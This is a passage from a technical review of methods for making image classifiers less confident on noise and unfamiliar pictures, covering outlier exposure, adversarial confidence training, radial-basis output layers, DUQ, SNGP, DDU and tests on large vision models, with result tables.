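| CIFAR-10 | Noise of −1 and +1 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 28.8 | 4.8 |
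| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 43.5 | 28.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Gaussian noise | 72.6 | 45.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Noise of −1 and +1 | 51.7 | 49.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Photographs of places | 63.6 | 0.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Other ImageNet classes | 67.3 | 11.6 |

After training with the photographs, the CIFAR-10 network detects noise almost perfectly but has more trouble with unfamiliar objects. The Tiny ImageNet network hardly ever confuses a photograph of a place with its own classes, but when it has to detect noise, it still raises false alarms on nearly half the real pictures. Noise is the harder test for this network, although it is often described as the easy one.

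Part of the trouble comes from using the highest probability as the score. Before the fine-tuning, the AUROC for Gaussian noise on Tiny ImageNet was 33.7 per cent, so the network was usually more confident on noise than on photographs. Fine-tuning raised it to 76.5 per cent, and ranking pictures by the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution instead of by the highest probability raised it to 97.1. With 200 classes, the two scores can differ a lot. For example, a network might give a photograph of a dog 30 per cent for each of three breeds and spread the remaining 10 per cent evenly over the other 197 classes. It might give a noise picture 30 per cent for one class and spread the rest evenly over the others. Both pictures have a confidence of 0.3, but the cross-entropy is 7.5 for the dog and 5.6 for the noise, which is close to the minimum of 5.3.

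Neither table shows how low the confidence on noise is, because both depend only on the ranking. A calibration test by Hendrycks and colleagues comes closer. They mixed equal numbers of real and outside pictures, counted every label on an outside picture as wrong, and measured the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy. For CIFAR-10, outlier training reduced the gap from 19.4 to 9.3 percentage points. A network that was perfectly calibrated on photographs and exactly uniform on everything else would still have a gap of about 7.1 points, because it would give 10 per cent confidence to labels that are always counted as wrong. So the average output on outside pictures must have been fairly close to uniform. Rescaling the confidence p to (p − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K), where K is the number of classes, turns 10 per cent into 0 and reduced the gap to 6.7 points.

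Fine-tuning with outliers raised the CIFAR-10 network's error only slightly, from 5.16 to 5.27 per cent. Training with outliers from the start gave an error of 4.26 per cent and better detection, but took longer.

The outliers never included noise, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ using a validation set that included uniform noise, so noise was not completely new to the procedure.

Noise worked badly as a source of training outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues used ordinary pictures distorted with noise, the network quickly memorised the pattern and got no better at detecting other kinds of outlier. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Training with 50,000 tiny images worked nearly as well as training with the larger sample, but a CIFAR-100 network gained hardly anything when its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Giving extra weight to the most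 difficult outliers helped with difficult test pictures but made the detection of noise slightly worse.

The outliers used to train a digit classifier to be unsure have to resemble digits. Dhamija and colleagues found that training on handwritten letters protected a digit classifier against CIFAR photographs, but training on the photographs didn't protect it against letters. The rubbish class that Li and colleagues tested in 2025 depended on its training examples in much the same way.

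### A uniform target or a background class

Dhamija and colleagues compared the uniform target with an extra background class. They trained small networks on MNIST digits, with letters as the outliers, and tested them on handwritten Devanagari characters, which were not used in training. They set the threshold so that 1 per cent of these characters passed as digits, then measured the share of real digits that the network accepted and labelled correctly. That share was 7.8 per cent with ordinary training, 75.3 per cent with the background class and 95.8 per cent with the uniform target.

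They think a background class is harder to learn because the network must map every kind of outlier to one region of the feature space. With a uniform target, an outlier can share some features with a digit as long as the outlier's features are weak.

Their second loss, called Objectosphere, makes that weakness explicit. It adds a penalty on the length of the feature vector F that feeds the logits:

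for an outlier: ‖F‖²

for a digit: (ξ − ‖F‖)² if ‖F‖ is below ξ, and otherwise 0

The readout has no offsets, so when F is zero all the logits are zero and the output is exactly uniform, much like an RBF network whose units all output near zero. A Gaussian unit's output falls to near zero far from its centre whatever the training set contained, whereas this network's features shrink only where it has been trained to shrink them. On Devanagari characters the average feature length was 32.3 with ordinary training and 2.2 with Objectosphere, against 76.8 for real digits. The share of digits read at the 1 per cent threshold rose slightly, to 96.6 per cent.

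The results on CIFAR-10 are much less clear. With half of CIFAR-100's groups of classes as outliers and house numbers as the test, the shares were 46.0 per cent for ordinary training and 48.0 for the background class. The uniform target did worse than ordinary training, at 42.8. Objectosphere reached 50.7, or 54.5 when the researchers multiplied the class probability by the feature length before applying the threshold.

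Hendrycks and colleagues also found that a reject class worked less well than a uniform target, but Bitterwolf and colleagues did not find this in their 2022 comparison. The large gap on MNIST may be partly due to Dhamija and colleagues' network for digits, which reduced each image to two features and so left little room for a separate background region.

### Training on the worst point near noise

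Hein and colleagues wanted a method that needs no collection of outliers, so they trained on blurred noise of the same kind as in their tests. This noise makes up half of each training batch. The penalty on a noise picture is the logarithm of the network's highest class probability. It is −0.07 when that probability is 92.8 per cent and reaches its minimum, −2.30, only when all ten class probabilities are equal.

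This simple version has the weakness that Goodfellow and colleagues had found. The network is unsure on noise pictures, yet pictures a short way from them still get high confidence. The full method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), therefore looks for the bad points during training:

max over all u within ±0.3 of the noise picture, in every pixel, of log(highest class probability at u)

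The search takes 40 steps of 0.0075 along the gradient, just enough to cross the permitted 0.3. The network then trains on the most confident point found. The search repeats at every update, so it keeps adapting to the current weights, whereas Nguyen and colleagues gave each network fooling images only after a whole round of evolution.

Changing every pixel by 0.3 isn't enough to turn plain uniform static into a typical digit. It moves a 784-pixel picture a distance of 8.4, and a typical digit is about 15.7 away. If the change could turn noise into digits, the penalty would work against correct classification. Hein and colleagues argue more generally that such an overlap between altered noise and real images has practically zero probability.

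In the reported tests, ACET considerably lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated collections of photographs, with a test error similar to that of ordinary training. The search took 200 steps in evaluation and 40 in training, so the networks were tested against a stronger attack than they had trained on. The main drawback, as in other forms of adversarial training, is the extra computation, because each noise picture requires 40 gradient calculations before the network can learn from it. A gradient search can also miss the true maximum, so a low result is evidence, but not proof, of low confidence around noise.

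### A guarantee from Gaussian units

Meinke and Hein add a proof with their method, which mixes a ReLU network's output with a uniform distribution. The proportions of the mixture depend on two densities, each built from 100 Gaussians, which are radial units. The design in effect adds an RBF network that controls how much of the ordinary network's confidence is kept.

The one-dimensional classifier with a logit gap of 2x shows the effect. Suppose the training examples come from two Gaussians of width 1, centered at −1 and +1, and the outside examples come from a single Gaussian of width 4, centered at 0. Training and outside examples are equally common.

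| Input | Confidence of the classifier alone | Probability that the input is from the training source | Confidence after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| x = 3 | 0.9975 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| x = 10 | almost 1 | about 10^−16 | 0.50 |

The confidence now falls with distance, but it also falls at x = 1, among the training examples, because the two densities overlap there. The overlap can be far smaller for images with hundreds of pixels. With 784 pixels, for example, doubling the width of a Gaussian makes its peak 2^784 times lower.

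Meinke and Hein prove that no class gets a probability above (1 + ε)/K once the distance exceeds a value that one can compute from the Gaussians. This value becomes very large if the outside Gaussians are only slightly wider than the training ones.

For pictures, which can't be arbitrarily far away, their bound over a neighbourhood is more useful. Take all pictures within a distance R of some noise picture. A training Gaussian whose centre is at distance d from the noise is at least d − R from every picture in that neighbourhood, which caps its density. An outside Gaussian at distance d is at most d + R away, which puts a floor under its density. Dividing the summed caps by the summed floors gives a number b that the ratio of the two densities can't exceed anywhere in the neighbourhood. With both sources equally common, the confidence there is at most

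(1 + K b) / (K (1 + b))

With ten classes, the limit is 11 per cent if b is 0.011 and 55 per cent if b is 1. The formula doesn't include the ReLU network, so the limit holds even if that network gives its answer 100 per cent confidence at every point.

Meinke and Hein tested other detectors inside neighbourhoods of uniform noise where their own ten-class model's confidence was provably below 11 per cent. They used a gradient search to look for the pictures there that each detector would score highest. On at least one data set, every other detector gave at least one of these pictures a better score than the median real test picture.

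Unlike ordinary pixel distance, the distance in these formulas gives more weight to directions in which the training pictures vary little, and static presumably varies a lot in those directions. A picture of an unfamiliar object is more like the training pictures in this respect, so b may well be too large for a useful limit. For such pictures, the model relies on its training, which includes the same uniform penalty on tiny web images as Outlier Exposure.

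Meinke and Hein report no loss of accuracy or of detection performance, and the mixing step itself can't change a label.

More powerful density models wouldn't give this guarantee, since nobody can directly control their behaviour far from the data. Hendrycks and colleagues tested PixelCNN++, which assigns a probability to a whole picture by predicting each pixel from the ones before it. After training on CIFAR-10, it detected Gaussian noise perfectly, but its AUROC was only 44.2 per cent for noise made up of −1s and +1s, and 15.8 per cent for images of house numbers. It assigned most house-number images a higher probability than the photographs it had trained on. Outlier Exposure raised the AUROC to 56.5 per cent for the −1 and +1 noise and 75.8 per cent for house numbers.

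### Bounds from intervals

In 2020, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein proposed another way to limit confidence over a neighbourhood. They applied interval arithmetic to the classifier itself, with no density model. If every pixel can change by up to 0.01, the weighted sum of a unit with 784 weights of size 1/7 can change by at most 0.01 × 784/7 = 1.12 in either direction. A ReLU turns an interval from l to u into one from max(0, l) to max(0, u). Repeating this layer by layer gives an interval for every logit difference, and so an upper limit on the confidence.

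The limit is always valid but can be far too high, because interval arithmetic doesn't account for how units depend on each other. If two units both output x, their difference is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives only the range −1 to 1. This excess accumulates over the layers, so the limit is usually useless for an ordinary network, and training has to minimise the limit itself on outliers. That restricts the weights the network can use and can reduce accuracy. Hein and colleagues remarked in 2018 that the comparable guarantees against adversarial examples were reasonable only for small networks.

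### Uncertain weights in the last layer

The Bayesian method of Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) does not need noise or outliers. In the two-class case, averaging over the last layer's weights only divides the logit gap by a positive number, so the predicted labels stay the same.

The confidence levels off far from the data because the uncertainty grows as fast as the gap. If the slope has mean m and standard deviation s, the confidence approaches

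1 / (1 + exp(−1.6 m/s))

for positive m. This equals 0.5 only if m is zero. With m/s = 2 it is the 0.96 of the earlier example. More training data usually narrows the distribution of the weights. Four times as much would roughly halve s, which raises the limit to 0.998, so a network that has learned its task thoroughly gets less protection on static.

With the later fix, in which the variance grows with the cube of the distance, the confidence tends to 0.5 however small s is. How soon this happens depends on the size of the added term. With m = 2 and a variance of x² + 0.01x³, the confidence is still 0.91 at x = 100 and only falls to 0.58 at x = 10,000. Image pixels have a fixed range, so the added term has to be large enough to lower the confidence noticeably within that range.

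## Radial units on top of deep networks, 2014 to 2026

A radial output layer could make a network cautious without training it on outliers or treating its weights as uncertain, provided the network can still learn its task. The deep RBF networks that Goodfellow and colleagues tried in 2014 could not learn theirs whenever they were radial enough to resist adversarial changes. These networks did not do well even on their training images, so they were underfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that models that are easy to optimise are also easy to mislead, and hoped that better optimisation methods might remove the need to choose between easy training and resistance to adversarial changes.

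Later researchers mostly adopted LeNet-5's compromise of using radial units only at the output, with ordinary layers below them. Most of the network is then as easy to train as any other, but the ordinary layers determine whether static ends up far from the stored points.

### A loss without the exponential

In *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, the output unit for class k computes

d_k = size of (A_k f(x) + b_k)

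where f(x) is the list of features, and training adjusts the matrix A_k and the vector b_k. The size is either the sum of the absolute values or the sum of the squares. If A_k leaves the features as they are, d_k measures how far they are from a centre at −b_k. The network chooses the class with the smallest d_k, or rejects the picture if even the smallest exceeds a threshold.

For each training picture the loss is

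d_correct + sum over the wrong classes of max(0, λ − d_j)

With λ = 50, a picture at distance 2 from the correct class, 10 from one wrong class and more than 50 from the rest has a loss of 2 + 40 = 42. Training lowers the distance to the correct class and raises the distance to the nearest wrong class until it reaches 50. The loss contains no exponential, so a distant unit doesn't stop learning as a Gaussian unit does. LeNet-5's loss has a related weakness. Training on a picture almost stops once the correct class is clearly the nearest and its penalty is well below the rubbish constant, because the two terms of the loss then almost cancel.

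On MNIST, the best version got 99.22 per cent of the test digits right, against 99.06 per cent for the same convolutional layers with a softmax. That is only 16 more digits in 10,000, but the radial output did not reduce accuracy. A version with plain squared distances to one centre per class got 98.46 per cent.

The best version reduces ten features to two numbers for each class, so d_k doesn't change when the features move in any of the other eight directions. Like the units in Vasconcelos's compromise network, each unit therefore accepts an endless strip of the feature space rather than a closed region.

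The paper also reports a test in which the researchers made 200 grey noise images, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and searched for the smallest change that would make a network classify each one as a chosen digit. The root-mean-square change per pixel was 0.019 for the softmax network and 0.040 for the radial one. When the researchers added noise to the training digits, it was 0.010 for the softmax network and 0.089 for the radial one.

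The search was harder with the radial network. The softmax network already labels every noise image as some digit, so the search only has to switch the label, but with the radial network it also has to get below the rejection threshold. A change of 0.089 per pixel moves an image a Euclidean distance of only 2.5, while such noise is about 14 from a typical digit. The radial network therefore accepts as digits some images that are close to noise and far from typical digits.

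### Centres that follow the features

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, went back to Gaussian outputs and found a way to train them. Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), gives each class c a centre e_c and computes

K_c = exp(−(mean squared difference between W_c f(x) and e_c) / (2σ²))

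where W_c is a learned matrix. The largest K_c decides the label and also serves as the confidence. With σ = 0.1, the value in the experiments on images, K_c is 0.61 if every coordinate is off by 0.1 and 0.01 if every coordinate is off by 0.3. The outputs are separate, so all of them can be near zero.

The loss treats each class as a yes-or-no question. For the correct class, the loss is −log K_c. The logarithm undoes the exponential and leaves the squared distance divided by 2σ², so the slope grows with distance instead of vanishing.

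The centres had been another source of instability, so DUQ sets them with a moving average. If a centre is at 1 and the features in the next batch average 2, the centre moves to about 1.01. Training keeps pushing the classes apart, which would still make the centres drift outwards, but a penalty on large weights prevents this.

With these changes the radial network was about as accurate as an ordinary one. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST, DUQ and a softmax network with the same layers both got 92.4 per cent right. On CIFAR-10, DUQ got 94.2 per cent right and the softmax network got 94.1.

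The full method also has a gradient penalty, which discourages the output from changing too little or too much when the pixels change. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing the training dataset's test images from images outside that dataset.

| Method | FashionMNIST against MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 against house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| Five softmax networks, averaged | 0.861 | 0.933 |
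| DUQ without the penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| DUQ with the penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| Likelihood ratio from generative models | 0.994 | 0.930 |

On FashionMNIST, the radial output accounted for nearly all the improvement in AUROC. The penalty added 0.007, which is about as large as the variation between training runs, and a stronger penalty lowered the AUROC. On CIFAR-10, the radial output by itself did worse than a softmax. Adding the penalty made it do better than the softmax, but reduced accuracy to 93.2 per cent and lengthened each pass through the training data to 103 seconds, compared with 21 for the softmax network.

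Van Amersfoort and colleagues report that the confidence, which is the largest K_c, is close to 1 for most CIFAR-10 pictures but spread evenly over the whole range for pictures of house numbers. If the spread were exactly even, half the house numbers would get a confidence above 0.5.

### How noise can land on a centre

Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that feature collapse caused the poor result on CIFAR-10. For example, suppose a classifier only has to tell 1s from 8s, and every 1 has 60 white pixels and every 8 has 120. The number of white pixels then separates the two classes perfectly, so training need not preserve any other feature. If a Gaussian unit for the 8s is centered at 120 and receives a picture with 120 white pixels scattered at random, the distance is 0 and the output is exp(0), or 1.

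In pixels, the scattered picture is far from any 8. It shares about 18 white pixels with any particular 8 and differs from it in about 203, a distance of about 14. A Gaussian unit on the raw pixels with γ = 0.06 would output about 0.000005. The unit that works on features gives the scattered picture and the 8 the same output whatever its width, because the earlier layers have discarded everything that distinguishes them.

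Collapse isn't always a fault. Van Amersfoort and colleagues imagine a task with two inputs, both normally within a few units of 0, in which the label depends only on the first. If both numbers are medical measurements, a classifier should probably flag the input (1, 1000). If the second is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier should ignore it, and making the classifier sensitive to it could make the task harder. The designer has to decide which changes in the input should matter, because the labels don't determine this.

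### Constraints that keep pictures apart

One can require different pictures to have different features. If h stands for the layers before the output, the requirement is

L_1 ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L_2 ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of pictures x and x′, with L_1 above zero. The lower limit rules out collapse. The upper limit stops tiny changes in the pixels from causing large changes in the features. The reader that counts white pixels breaks the lower limit, since it gives an 8 and the scattered picture the same feature.

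DUQ's gradient penalty only encourages this. It adds

λ (‖gradient of (K_1 + … + K_C) with respect to the pixels‖² − 1)²

to the loss, so the summed output should change at a rate of about 1 as the pixels change. In a test on two-dimensional data, a version that penalised only slopes above 1 left patches of high confidence outside the data, but the two-sided version didn't. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their own explanation of this "speculative". A single output has a single gradient direction, so for a picture with 784 pixels the penalty leaves 783 directions free, and the features can still collapse along those.

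Liu and colleagues chose a constraint that provably limits how much a network can shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs. They use residual networks, in which each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If two inputs are 1 apart and their corrections differ by at most α, the outputs are between 1 − α and 1 + α apart. Over N blocks the limits become (1 − α)^N and (1 + α)^N. To keep α below 1, they apply spectral normalisation. After every training step they estimate the most that each weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scale the matrix down if this exceeds a set limit.

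The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With α = 0.5 and 12 blocks, L_1 is about 0.0002, so two pictures 10 apart may have features only 0.002 apart. The proof also assumes that a block's output has as many numbers as its input. If a network reduces the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture to a few hundred features, some different pictures must share features, because no continuous map into fewer dimensions can keep all points separate. Liu and colleagues cite work in which a large reduction in dimensions approximately preserves distances. That seems plausible for photographs, which probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 ways, but less so for static, in which every pixel varies independently.

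Their full method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), also replaces the usual output layer with a Gaussian process that uses the kernel exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). Computing this exactly would take too much computation for a large training set, so SNGP approximates the kernel with 1,024 cosines of random weighted sums of the features. Each logit is a weighted sum of these cosines and has a variance, and the network averages the softmax over that uncertainty. A cosine doesn't shrink with distance as a Gaussian unit does, but far from the data the terms mostly cancel, so the logits fluctuate around zero.

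On CIFAR-10, SNGP got 95.9 per cent of images right, against 96.0 for an ordinary network. Liu and colleagues measured how well each network detected house numbers by the area under the precision-recall curve. The ordinary network scored 0.781, spectral normalisation alone 0.974, the Gaussian process alone 0.976 and both together 0.990. DUQ scored 0.973. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100, neither part helped alone (0.879 and 0.876, against 0.882 for the ordinary network), but the two together reached 0.923. This fits the theory well, since an output that measures distance is of little use if the features don't preserve distance.

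### A density fitted after training

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether DUQ and SNGP need their special output layers. Their method, DDU, trains a residual network with a softmax and spectral normalisation. After training, it fits each class's features with a Gaussian that has its own mean and covariance. DDU treats a picture as unfamiliar if its features have low density under these Gaussians, and it still takes the label and its probability from the softmax.

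The table gives results for networks with the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs. The last three columns give the AUROC, in per cent, for three kinds of images from outside CIFAR-10.

| Method | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (entropy as score) | 96.0 | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| DUQ | 94.6 | 93.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| SNGP | 96.0 | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
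| DDU | 96.0 | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Five softmax networks (entropy) | 96.6 | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |

DUQ does worse than an ordinary softmax in every column, and SNGP is no better than a softmax on house numbers. These results are hard to reconcile with the jump from 0.781 to 0.990 that Liu and colleagues reported for networks of the same design. About 26,000 of the 36,000 test pictures are house numbers. If those count as the positives, random scores would get 0.72, so 0.781 is barely better than chance, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues found the softmax far above chance. Liu and colleagues ranked the pictures with a score that worked better for distance-aware models. This may have put the ordinary network at a disadvantage, which would explain part of the difference.

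DDU also measures distance, because a Gaussian density depends on the distance to a stored point, adjusted for how much the features vary in each direction. Its success suggests that the network needn't train with radial outputs, and that distance is more useful as a separate number.

Mukhoti and colleagues give a reason to separate doubt between classes from doubt about unfamiliar inputs. If the features of an ambiguous digit lie halfway between two centres, DUQ may give both classes a low output. With σ = 0.1 and a difference of 0.3 from each centre in every coordinate, K_c is 0.01 for both classes, and a threshold of 0.5 would reject the digit along with the static. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had noted that training can move the centres of overlapping classes closer together, which would raise both outputs, but they had no formal way to tell the two kinds of doubt apart.

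To test this, Mukhoti and colleagues mixed MNIST with generated digits that had several plausible labels, and used clothing images from FashionMNIST as the outside pictures. Softmax entropy was high on the ambiguous digits but took any value on clothing. Feature density separated clothing from digits in a residual network with spectral normalisation, but the densities overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, two older designs without residual blocks. Feature density therefore worked or failed depending on the layers beneath it, as one would expect if feature collapse were the cause.

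### Blurred pictures and larger tasks

A detector can recognise unfamiliar pictures perfectly yet provide no information about the classifier's mistakes on familiar ones. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, therefore tested whether the uncertainty of such methods follows the error rate as pictures gradually change. They artificially damaged pictures and, for networks that label every pixel of a street scene, used changes in a driving simulator. The methods detected unfamiliar data well, but many were poorly calibrated under these changes.

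Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of the constraints on the features. For some techniques, strength correlated only weakly with detection and calibration. This is some evidence against the theory that the constraints work by preventing collapse, since stronger constraints should then help more, at least up to a point.

The results of Liu and colleagues on damaged CIFAR-10 photographs agree with this criticism for DUQ but not for SNGP. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 15.3 percentage points for an ordinary network, 18.3 for DUQ and 9.0 for SNGP. Postels and colleagues emphasise a different measure of calibration. A 2026 review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, repeats the warning that these methods' reliability depends on the network's design and training.

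DUQ has also been difficult to use on larger tasks. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to reach reasonable quality with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The researchers suspected the gradient penalty and replaced it with spectral normalisation. After careful tuning they could train the whole network, but its AUROC for house numbers was 88.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 6.3, compared with 89.6 and 1.6 for DDU. SNGP seems to work better on large tasks. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a ResNet-50 with SNGP had a lower calibration error on ImageNet than an average of several ordinary networks.

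### Several radial layers

Khanna, Ling and colleagues (2025) returned to the problem of 2014 in *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, which stacks RBF layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the outputs of its Gaussian units by learned vectors and adds up the results, with no offset, so an input far from every centre produces a vector of zeros. The last layer has one Gaussian unit per class, each with its own yes-or-no loss.

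Ordinary training of a network with several RBF layers produced an accurate classifier with a serious fault. The early layers had centres near every class but one, so they output zeros for images of the remaining class. A later layer had a centre at zero with that class's label. The early layers also output zeros for any input far from the data, so the network assigns such inputs to that class with high confidence. Vasconcelos had to choose the weights by hand to make an RBF network assign a class when its units output zeros, but here training produced much the same fault.

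To prevent this, Khanna and colleagues pass a second signal through the network. Each layer multiplies the signal by the output of its most active unit, and the result limits the outputs of the next layer. The signal can recover by only about 5 per cent per layer. If the highest outputs in three layers are 0.9, 0.001 and 0.9, the signal falls to about 0.001 at the second layer and stays there, so the final confidence is low. At first, training made the limit ineffective by widening at least one unit in each layer until its output stayed near 1 at any distance. Khanna and colleagues therefore reduce a unit's output as it gets wider.

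Repeatedly multiplying by numbers below 1 also shrinks the gradients, so these networks still can't be very deep. A four-layer version on MNIST pixels got just over 97.5 per cent of the test digits right, well below LeNet-5's accuracy, and separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.95.

For photographs, Khanna and colleagues trained only the RBF layers, using features from large pretrained networks that they left unchanged. The next table shows results on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with features from Meta's DINOv2. It gives the AUROC in per cent, first for outside pictures similar to ImageNet's and then for less similar ones. The methods in the last three rows compare a picture's features with stored features or class statistics, without an RBF layer.

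| Method | Accuracy | Similar | Less similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF layers | 78.6 | 78.8 | 92.6 |
| Softmax confidence | 77.9 | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | 77.9 | 77.5 | 94.7 |
| Distance to stored class patterns (SHEE) | 77.9 | 83.6 | 94.1 |
| Distance using class statistics (RMDS) | 77.9 | 83.8 | 96.3 |

The RBF layers were about as accurate as the softmax here, except on CIFAR-100, where their accuracy was 2 to 3 points lower. They detected outside pictures much better than softmax confidence did, and were ahead in every comparison over four training collections and two sets of features. Adding more layers slightly improved detection with RBF layers and worsened it with ReLU layers. But RMDS, a distance score, did better than the RBF layers in 14 of 16 comparisons, which agrees with DDU's result that such a score can work well on top of an ordinary classifier.

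The choice of features mattered more than the radial layer in at least one case. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the RBF layers had an AUROC of 80.5 per cent for the less similar pictures when they used features from a ResNet trained to classify ImageNet, and 93.2 per cent when they used DINOv2 features, a gain of 12.7 points. Replacing softmax confidence with RBF layers on the DINOv2 features added 5.9 points, up from 87.3 per cent. Khanna and colleagues hypothesise that DINOv2 suffers less from feature collapse because it trained on far more pictures and without a classification loss.

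## Noise images and large vision models, 2021 to 2026

The networks that labelled static as digits or frogs in 2014 were small by current standards. Later networks are deeper, train on far more pictures and often use attention. Plain noise seems to fool many of them less often, although images optimised to fool them still work. Scores that measure distance to stored points, as radial units do, fail on some of the simplest pictures.

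### Outputs that drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, dispute the common view that networks grow overconfident on unfamiliar pictures. They propose that the outputs tend towards one fixed answer, the best that a network could give if it ignored its input. This "optimal constant solution" is the f that minimises

(1/N) × (L(f, y_1) + … + L(f, y_N))

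where y_1 to y_N are the training labels and L is the training loss. With cross-entropy, f is the list of class frequencies, which for MNIST or CIFAR-10 is close to uniform.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of pictures and one of Amazon reviews, and tested them on altered data or data from another source. The tests included damaged CIFAR-10 photographs, sketches of ImageNet objects and skin photographs from another country. For each test set, they trained a simple second classifier to tell its examples from the training data. The more easily it could do so, the closer the original network's outputs tended to be to the constant. They measured this closeness for each example before averaging. Averaging the outputs first could have hidden confident answers that contradicted one another, because these could also average out to the class frequencies.

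The proposed explanation is that the signal from an unfamiliar picture shrinks as it passes through the network. After training, each layer is sensitive to only the few directions in its input that training pictures use. Suppose a layer responds to two directions out of 100. A training picture with features of 3 and 4 in those directions, and 0 elsewhere, produces a signal of length 5. An unfamiliar picture may have features of the same total length spread evenly, 0.5 in each direction, which produce a signal of length only 0.7. The signal shrinks further over successive layers until the offsets dominate the output. In trained networks, the offsets alone produced an output close to the optimal constant. In a silent RBF network, by contrast, nothing makes the offsets match the class frequencies.

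This is compatible with the theorem that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 along almost every ray, because the theorem concerns scaling a picture up, which makes it longer without changing its direction. In a ReLU network without offsets, multiplying the picture by 7 multiplies every feature by 7, which restores the signal of 0.7 to about 5. A damaged or unfamiliar picture differs in direction while its pixels stay in the valid range, so its features can shrink. The paper's theory assumes inputs of length at most 1, which excludes the long inputs in the theorem. The noise of Goodfellow and colleagues was three times as long as a digit and also differed in direction, so its features could have lost two thirds of their length and still been as long as a digit's.

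This pattern has two exceptions. An MNIST network produced larger features on digits altered with the fast gradient sign method than on ordinary digits, and its outputs were farther from the constant. In networks that estimate a person's age from a photograph, blurring the pictures moved the outputs towards the constant, but impulse noise moved them away from it and raised the age estimates. Kang and colleagues suspect that these networks had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Noise that resembles a useful feature can therefore still produce a strong answer. Most of their test pictures also show real things, so the results are weaker evidence about pure static.

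The drift alone doesn't make a classifier abstain. Kang and colleagues trained one set of networks to predict the reward for each possible action, which was 1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining. As noise increased, these networks abstained more often. Standard classifiers trained on the same pictures almost never did, because abstaining is never the correct label in their training data.

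### Seventeen simple tests for ImageNet classifiers

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, tested ImageNet classifiers on pictures that contain no object. They made 17 sets of 400 synthetic images, including uniform and Gaussian noise, photographs with shuffled pixels, blurred noise, coloured stripes and plain black, white or grey. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95 per cent of real ImageNet photographs. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10 per cent of the synthetic images.

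The table gives the percentage of images accepted, so lower is better. ViT is a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, and ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional design. "Pretrained" networks were first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,800 classes. The distance score (Mahalanobis distance) measures how far a picture's features are from the nearest class mean, with more weight on directions in which the features vary little. In the noise images, each colour value is 0 or 1 at random.

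| Network | Score | Black | Grey | Noise | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, pretrained | Softmax confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| ViT, pretrained | Distance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | Softmax confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | Distance | 100 | 100 | 42.5 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet only | Softmax confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet only | Distance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 |

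In these three networks, a threshold on softmax confidence rejects all the noise images. Confidence on the noise also seems to be low in absolute terms, not just lower than on photographs. For one ViT and an older ResNet-50, Bitterwolf and colleagues report that the threshold is 38 per cent confidence. If the thresholds in the table are similar, confidence on every noise image was far below the 92.8 per cent typical of the MNIST maxout network's errors in 2014.

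Other networks did worse. DeiT3 is a vision transformer that was also trained on ImageNet-21k, but with a different recipe. It is slightly more accurate than the ViT on ImageNet. On its worst test, its softmax confidence accepted 72.8 per cent of the images, compared with 4.2 per cent for the ViT. So neither the transformer design nor a large training set is enough to prevent the problem.

The distance scores did far worse on these tests. Bitterwolf and colleagues tried three scores that use features directly on 26 classifiers, and each score failed at least two tests on 21 or more of the classifiers. Yet such scores are among the best at rejecting photographs of unfamiliar objects. For the pretrained ViT, the distance score accepted 27.5 per cent of such photographs on average, compared with 51.9 per cent for softmax confidence. A score that does well on unfamiliar animals can still accept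 every black picture, which a camera might produce with its lens covered.

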